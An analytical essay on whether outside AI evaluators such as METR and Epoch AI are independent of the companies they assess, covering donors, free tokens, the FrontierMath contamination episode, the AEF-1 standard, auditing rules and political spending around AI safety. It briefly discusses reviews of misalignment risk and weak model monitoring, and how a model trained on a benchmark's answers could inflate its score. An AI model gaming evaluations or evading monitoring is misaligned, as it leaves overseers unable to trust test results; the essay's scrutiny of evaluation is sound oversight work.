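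A company can withdraw an evaluator's access by not inviting it back. Suppose an evaluator hopes to test ten models over three years and thinks a blunt report would raise its chance of losing all ten invitations from 5 to 25 percent. A blunt report would then mean two fewer evaluations on average, while gentler wording would have no visible downside. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its report even if the company makes no threats and doesn't intend to retaliate.

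Evaluators also need a lot of computing. AI companies charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and testing an agent on tasks that take hours uses many of them. Free tokens cost the company less than their list price, but the evaluator would have to pay list price to replace them. The evaluator depends more on the company if it also uses free tokens for its everyday research, because losing them would then disrupt work unrelated to testing the company's models.

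Some relevant facts are confidential, such as how a company trained a model, what its staff say about it and which incidents it has not disclosed. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR, the best-known evaluator, both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Access to confidential material can help an evaluator judge better, but readers can check less of its work because it has promised to keep that material secret.

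Evaluators also compete with AI companies for staff. METR has said that it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, but struggles to match the companies' pay. METR's researchers know that these companies might hire them later.

### METR's donors and rules

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and reviews companies' claims about safety. It says on its website that it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names 17 donors or groups of donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy. The list does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. METR also has a small contract to give technical help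 to the European AI Office.

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, more than Epoch AI has received from its listed donors since 2022. METR's *Why donate?* credits a wide range of independent donors with keeping its evaluations trustworthy. METR lists 17 donors but not how much each gave, so outsiders can't check how wide the range is. The concentration index would be about 590 if all 17 had given equal sums, and over 9,000 if one had given 95 percent. Epoch publishes the amounts, so outsiders can see that it depends on one donor.

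METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its earlier rule allowed employees of the companies it was testing to supply just under half of its funding, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers. The stricter rule costs METR more in lost donations now than it would have a few years ago, because thousands of Anthropic employees hold shares they can sell and many want to give to this field.

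METR's ban has a gap for pooled funds. An Anthropic engineer might give to a fund whose managers later decide to support METR. Because the engineer did not direct the gift to METR, the rule as worded may not apply, even though some of the money came from Anthropic shares. METR could close the gap by asking pooled funds what share of their money comes from company staff.

The ban also covers only money. METR takes a significant quantity of free tokens from companies for evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's would be worth millions of dollars. METR discloses the tokens, but "no company funding" is true only if funding means cash.

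### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

On 14 September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argued that METR cannot be independent because Good Ventures funds the whole network of AI safety groups and holds Anthropic stock, which he estimated was worth $7.7 billion. He reasoned that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

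The payroll claim is unsupported. Bass describes a chain of investments and grants, none of which is a payment from Anthropic to METR. The free tokens are the closest thing to a payment, but they are not part of his posted argument.

The link through Good Ventures is indirect and probably small. Gyges, who is also hostile to the arrangement, traces the link more carefully. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and METR seems to have mostly cut that tie. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. If that grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14 percent of the total. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly understood where the money would end up, but admits that he can't prove it. Even if he is right, METR could lose the grant and keep most of its budget. Bass's argument would fit Epoch better,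 because Epoch depends on Coefficient.

Bass overlooked a more direct link between Anthropic and METR. METR's list of funding sources includes grants recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. METR does not say how much it received from these grants.

Bass's theory is also hard to test, because no METR finding about the safety of Anthropic's models could count against it. If METR found the models safe, Bass could argue that it was protecting Anthropic's share price. If METR found them dangerous, he could argue that it was feeding the "doom" that he says Anthropic uses to win favourable rules.

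METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's biography *Holden Karnofsky*, written before he joined Anthropic, lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

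These personal ties seem a more serious problem for METR than its donors do. A researcher may never think about a foundation's portfolio, but she will notice if her report is going to embarrass someone she sees socially. Gyges compares the arrangement to an accountant auditing people they have lived with or dated.

### FrontierMath

The clearest case of late disclosure by an evaluator involves Epoch AI and OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems it had commissioned from professional mathematicians. Existing models solved under 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent, and Epoch revised its paper the same day to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

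Few people noticed OpenAI's funding until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

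OpenAI's access to the solutions mattered more than its funding, because a company that has a test's answers could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Its score would then mean much less. As a safeguard, Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. A model that had memorised the solutions to the other 250 would do much worse on those 50.

That check can catch only heavy cheating. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, the standard error of its score is about 6 points on 50 problems and about 3 on 250. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is nearly 7 points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could plausibly be due to chance. A company that gained 5 points from seeing the answers would probably go undetected.

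No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent. That model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score is not proof of cheating. Epoch was willing to publish the result even though it embarrassed its client.

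Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Under this rule, Epoch could not sign another contract like the original one for FrontierMath, which let the client decide when readers learned its name. Epoch lists that contract alongside two OpenAI contracts from 2026, one for an audit of the benchmark's data and one for software that checks answers to unsolved problems. OpenAI remains a client, but the benchmark has other sponsors. Coefficient paid $70,000 for improvements to it in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of its unsolved problems.

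### Anthropic brings in outsiders

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development of AI. He promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In response, Gyges pointed out that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thought METR, with about 35 staff, was far too small to check a company that employs thousands. METR had earlier said that it had never claimed to audit anyone, and that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots.

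Before it named METR, Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would embed staff to attack Anthropic's newest models in tests, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither existed yet.

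On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and more than a hundred others. It asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet this condition because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The other conditions include full editorial control, several evaluators with different views, and protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

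Accenture is less dependent on Anthropic than a small nonprofit might be. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 percent of that. But Accenture has bet a good deal of its business on Claude, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for clients whose systems Accenture has built with it.

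By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access close to that of its own risk staff, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to that standard than Accenture, but its free tokens leave some doubt about whether it fully meets it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), reported that the team had six members, that Anthropic had given them company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

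Five days later METR published a review written under older and much worse terms, which would have let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic had earlier concluded in a risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because its safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic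 commented.

The larger assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

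METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

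Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential information that could help its rivals move faster. METR had won the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion rested on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

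The formal terms alone reveal little about the two episodes. Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely, but it removed nothing. Its powers in November were narrower, but it used them heavily. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's report, while the November team had seen the company's internal data, so there was far more to hide in November.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but noted that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

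### Are critical findings evidence of independence?

METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of that argument rested on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported it.

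METR reached a similar view of Anthropic's August report on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report made this claim with less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

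These criticisms are specific, and outsiders could not have made some of them. They are good evidence that METR reads carefully and is willing to annoy Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it would reject a conclusion Anthropic cared about. Even an evaluator that depends on a company has a reason to publish moderate criticism, because its endorsement is no use to the company if it praises everything.

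Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be independent or dependent. If independent evaluators criticise the company's reasoning in 80 percent of their reviews and dependent ones do so in 60 percent, a critical review raises the chance that the evaluator is independent only from 50 to 57 percent. If independent evaluators reject the company's main conclusion in 10 percent of their reviews and dependent ones do so in 1 percent, a single rejection raises that chance from 50 to 91 percent.

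METR did not publish a rejection like that in its reviews from October 2025 and May, October and November 2026. In all four, it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. With the same invented numbers, four acceptances in a row would lower the chance that METR was independent from 50 to 41 percent. The drop is small because even an independent evaluator would usually agree. Anthropic may also have been right. No catastrophe has followed, though that is weak evidence about a risk that everyone involved thought was small.

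The November finding, that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, is also hard to classify as criticism. It is alarming to someone worried about losing control of AI, but it was excellent news for someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares that month. An evaluator could have been glad to publish it either to please the company or to warn the public.

It would be stronger evidence if METR published a report that Anthropic strongly disputed and still had its desks and tokens a year later. That would suggest that METR is willing to publish unwelcome findings and that Anthropic is willing to tolerate them. The forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, which would make publishing such a report less risky for METR.

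### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum had already tried to define independence. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard has about 19 pages of conditions and a checklist that evaluators fill in and attach to their reports. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

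The forum's most persistent critic is the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he pointed out that staff move between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the forum's 12 member organisations, and that people who invest in AI companies fund many of those organisations. He charted these links with heavy help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes. His main point is about whether evaluators appear neutral. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

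He also quoted METR's own conflict-of-interest policy against it. Under the policy, staff are supposed to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but METR's staff are not outsiders, so a survey of outsiders would answer the question better than staff can by imagining the reaction.

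People involved with the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it, and five days after his first article he published a list of its loopholes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he complains that AEF-1 cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. He does not report any reply from the forum to the list.

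Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause does not mention competitors, so OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic. His example is Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. An early investor rarely controls a company, and he acknowledges that nothing public suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. Clause 2.4(3) would also require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The gap is still worth closing. American panels that write heart treatment guidelines count a tie to a competing drug's maker as a conflict of interest. A panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

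**Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not ask about last year's job or next year's. The journal *PNAS* makes authors disclose interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases in which a similar rule, or a question about job offers, would have made a difference:

- One researcher consulted for OpenAI and appears among the contributors to its safety document for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
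- Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in the report does not mention his old job.
- One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct.

The third case is the most serious, because a person hoping for an offer has a reason to please the company now. Bak-Coleman found it in METR's own disclosures, so METR told its readers more than AEF-1 required. That is to METR's credit, but a standard has to work for less forthcoming evaluators too. The other two cases are milder. A former employee may be too kind or too harsh to an old employer, but readers can allow for either if they know about the job.

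**Family and friends (section 2.4).** Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too lenient about conflicts involving relatives, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and then sets up a group to evaluate it. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. An honest evaluator would probably disclose it under the general duty, but that leaves the decision to the person with the conflict.

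He next objects that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. That is true of any disclosure form. Only a contract can help, for instance by guaranteeing access for a fixed number of years whatever the evaluator finds. His last objection is that an evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. For METR, one extra sentence about Tallinn's holding in Anthropic would address the most obvious example.

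### How accountants handle the same conflicts

Gyges and Bak-Coleman both compare evaluators with older professions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from independent auditing, so evaluators accept the comparison. US rules for auditors of listed companies are much stricter than AEF-1 about owning shares in a client or taking a job there, but looser about who pays.

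| Tie | Auditors of US listed companies | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for the work | Normal, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee | METR refuses cash and takes tokens; Accenture takes cash |
| Shares in the company | Banned for the audit team and their spouses and dependants | Anthropic says evaluators should hold none |
| Talks about a job with the company | The auditor must report them and leave the audit | AEF-1 has no specific question |
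| A previous job at the company | No work on the audit of any period when the person worked there | AEF-1 asks only about simultaneous work |
| An auditor becomes the company's finance chief | The firm generally cannot audit the company for a year | No equivalent in AEF-1 |

Under these rules, METR would have had to take the person with the possible job at Anthropic off the team, because disclosure would not have been enough. The former OpenAI employee could not have assessed models from his time there.

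Gyges's point about accountants who date their clients is also sound. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought cases over two partners at the accounting firm Ernst & Young. One was romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had grown too friendly with a client's finance chief. The firm paid $9.3 million to settle the cases, neither of which required proof that the accounts were wrong.

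Strict rules on personal ties are easier to follow in a profession with hundreds of thousands of members. If METR excluded everyone who had worked at a leading AI company, had friends at one or might want a job there, it could lose many of the people who understand the models best. A sensible first step would be to apply the accountants' rule on job talks, which affects few people at a time, and to require disclosure of other ties.

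In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, in response to the scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron's accounts had turned out to be fraudulent, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it had broken away before Enron collapsed and had no part in the audit. An accounting firm with a joint billion-dollar investment in a client's business would almost certainly be barred from auditing that client.

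## Public campaigns against AI safety funding, and the industry money on the other side

Kevin Bass posted his audit of METR's donors on 14 September 2026, six days after a resignation at Anthropic set off the biggest public argument so far about AI risk. Dozens of other accounts attacked AI safety groups that month, many over the groups' donors. The tactic was about a year old by then, and people on both sides have used it.

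### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who he said had spent $1 billion, a sum he took from Weiss-Blatt's map. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited a poll as evidence that "propaganda money" had worked. In the poll, 83 percent of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

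The poll is poor evidence that effective altruists' money shaped American opinion. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gave the same two figures alongside 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Americans were about as doubtful as people in other rich Western countries, and nobody has suggested that effective altruists shaped opinion in the Netherlands. A billion-dollar campaign about human extinction should also have made people afraid of extinction, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs.

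A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders of all parties agreed. This fairly described the donor's views but did not address Sacks's accusation that it had changed other people's. The New York Times reported at the end of that month that Sacks himself still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI.

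### OpenAI's subpoenas

Sacks could only guess at coordination between the groups, but OpenAI had already used a lawsuit to demand documents. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Other groups had publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on X that the company found this pattern suspicious, as TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). He wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working together.

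Part of OpenAI's request was reasonable. If Musk had paid for Encode's brief, a judge would have been reading Musk's argument under another name, and federal appeals courts require groups that file such briefs to say whether a party paid for them. But TechCrunch also reported that OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that OpenAI's critics had supported and that had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. Musk's money also isn't needed to explain why several nonprofits would object when a charity worth hundreds of billions of dollars loosens its charitable obligations.

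### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a thread on X that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The thread had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

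Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Polls had turned against data centres in February and March, so the audience was already angry with the industry. He also points to research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous reach is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

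Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had belonged to a network of "doomers" before he joined either company and that the network had planned his media campaign. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, thought Coxon's fears were sincere. The news site Pirate Wires then cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm, DEY., had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) copied that post to the conservative forum Free Republic. If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about how spontaneous his campaign was. Their claim has no bearing on the content of his warning, which Hubinger and Joe Benton, both Anthropic safety researchers, had endorsed.

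Other critics made the charge about the whole field. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the fear gives evaluators more power. Several of these links exist, including the grants that fund the Tarbell Center's reporters. But OpenAI and Hugging Face, not a safety group, disclosed the year's most alarming incident, the breach in July. The group also objects that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government, so, like Cruz, it would not be satisfied if public money replaced private donors.

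On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated AI slowdown. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examined the two nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from AI company employees. Page Hedley, who leads one of them, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. Steven Adler, another of its leaders, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so his background does not fit the allegation well.

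Chains like these are easy to find in a small field. If 1,000 people each have ties to 30 others at random, about 600 of them will be within two links of any given person. Real ties cluster, which lowers the number, but nearly everyone would be within three links. The Stanford Review would also fail a test based on such links. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, also co-founded the newspaper. Sacks worked on it as a student, and so did Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, who has given money to the AI industry's political campaign. None of that shows that the industry wrote Wang's article. Evidence of premeditation would be a plan or a message from before 21 July, when the companies disclosed the breach. Wang's argument relies instead on donors, past jobs and the order of events.

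### Who was behind the backlash

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, which he sorted into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third targeted METR. All of them spiked after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to pace AI development. The accounts that pushed them included those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the pro-AI advocacy group Innovation Council Action, and Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors).

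Johnston chose the accounts because they were making these arguments, so it is unsurprising that they made them often. He would need a comparison group to show that industry accounts drove the wave rather than joined it. A spike after the biggest AI story of the year would also have happened without coordination. He reports that some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties and that a few were on the left. Johnston is also an advocate. He runs The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to behave more responsibly. It refuses direct contributions from those companies and their leaders. He concedes that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, but argues that the accusation of a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Even if he is right about the accusers, the accusation could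 still be true of the safety groups.

In January Johnston could only point out that conservative influencers were posting suspiciously similar attacks on a chip bill. His colleague Philip Dowdell provided better evidence in November, when he traced the links in such posts for Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Many of the links passed through a tracking address that identifies the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell connects the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays by the click or sign-up. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns and more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money. Most of the campaigns favoured the industry, and only three promoted articles that were cautious about AI.

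The links are good evidence of payment but usually do not identify the client. One post was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. The connection to Innovation Council Action is looser and rests partly on campaigns that promoted articles by one of its advisers. Urban Legend declined to comment.

### The industry's political money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light regulation, and planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). According to federal records listed in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. All of them own large stakes in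 AI companies that strict rules could make less valuable.

Some of the spending is still not public. By mid-October the network had spent about $28 million on races and had just over $20 million left, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That leaves more than $25 million of those three gifts to account for. Running costs would explain some of it. The super PAC also funds Build American AI, which reports its spending in less detail because it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on issues and does not have to name its donors.

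Leading the Future's donors proved less committed than its launch suggested. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. This was presumably a second instalment, since the couple's first $25 million is still in the records. An aide to Ron Conway, a Democratic investor, was quoted as saying that Conway regretted giving. The group reported no new donations for the quarter that ended in September.

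Innovation Council Action, also a 501(c)(4), is much harder to examine, and outsiders cannot identify its donors. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 with a promise to spend $100 million on the midterms, and Sacks endorsed it. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by June, and a related super PAC closed without raising or spending anything. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) later reported that a Utah filing listed three directors, two of them senior executives of Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. Sacks had accused a network of hidden influence a year earlier. A Craft spokesperson said that the firm was neither a donor nor involved, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

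### Think tanks with company money

Companies pay for research as well as campaigns. Technology papers from the Brookings Institution have often carried a note that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft give the institution general support. The note is useful, but readers can't tell from it how large the gifts are or what would happen if a scholar annoyed a donor.

New America, another Washington think tank, is a rare test case for donor influence. It had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran its research on monopolies, publicly praised a record European fine on Google. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that she later pushed out Lynn and his team. Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision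 and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. The public can't tell whose account is right, but the other scholars there learned that Lynn and his team left after he criticised a donor.

The Tony Blair Institute, which the former British prime minister set up to advise governments, depends heavily on a single donor. The foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has given or promised it well over £200 million since 2021, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale. The institute urges governments to adopt AI quickly and link their data. Oracle sells databases, cloud computing and hospital record systems to governments. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that countries should put all their data, including health records, in one place where AI could use it. That month the institute published a plan for a British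 national data library. The institute denies that it works for Oracle.

The selection effect could explain all of this, because Blair was keen on technology in government long before Ellison's money arrived. The basic proposal also has support from people Ellison does not pay. Cathie Sudlow, a medical researcher, recommended joining up British health data in a 2024 review for the government's chief medical officer and others. A minister could therefore accept that part and look much harder at what only the institute recommends, especially how fast to buy and from whom. Ellison's commercial interest is more direct than any that Coefficient has.

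### The safety side's political money

Public First is the safety side's response to Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it, and its main organisation is a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February (Anthropic, 2026) and announced a second $20 million gift in July. Neither gift may fund efforts to elect a candidate. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC, which may spend it on elections (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

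The restriction on Anthropic's gifts limits election spending less than it appears to. A 501(c)(4) may spend money on elections as long as this is less than half of what it does, so a group whose donors cared only about elections would have to spend more than half of their money on something else. But if Anthropic pays for $40 million of polling and public education, the group can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections and stay within the limit.

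Most of Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are anonymous. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, including Anthropic's first $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). A few donors of the remaining $60 million are known because they gave directly to the super PACs. When donors give to the nonprofit and it then pays a super PAC, only the nonprofit appears in federal records. Transformer calculated in the spring that at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic had reached the super PACs this way, and called it ironic that a group whose top policy issue is transparency should hide its donors. It also noted that Leading the Future, for all its faults, named all its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who had openly given $500,000, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

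Public First's secrecy about its donors makes it easy for critics to get its funding wrong. Wang wrote that the group was primarily funded by Anthropic. By the group's own figures, Anthropic's share was a quarter in June and no more than about 40 percent after the July gift, but Public First cannot expect people to believe those figures while it refuses to name its other donors.

| Organisation | Known donors | What outsiders can see | What the donors could gain |
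|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Names and amounts | Lighter rules for companies they own shares in |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future | Other donors hidden | Probably the same |
| Innovation Council Action | None | Directors only | Unknown |
| Public First's super PACs | Amodei, Cohen, Public First Action | Names, except behind the nonprofit | For Amodei, rules that suit Anthropic better than its rivals |
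| Public First Action | Anthropic ($40 million) | Other donors hidden | The same for Anthropic; unknown for the rest |
| Tony Blair Institute | Ellison's foundation | Main donor known | Sales for Oracle |

People disagree most about what Anthropic would gain from AI regulation. Sacks says the company wants regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Strict rules would be harder on smaller companies, as Raji said of licensing, but they would also cost Anthropic more than no rules, and several could delay its products. Individual donors to the safety super PACs are often researchers at AI companies, who could lose money if those companies had to slow down.

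### When a donor's interest counts as evidence

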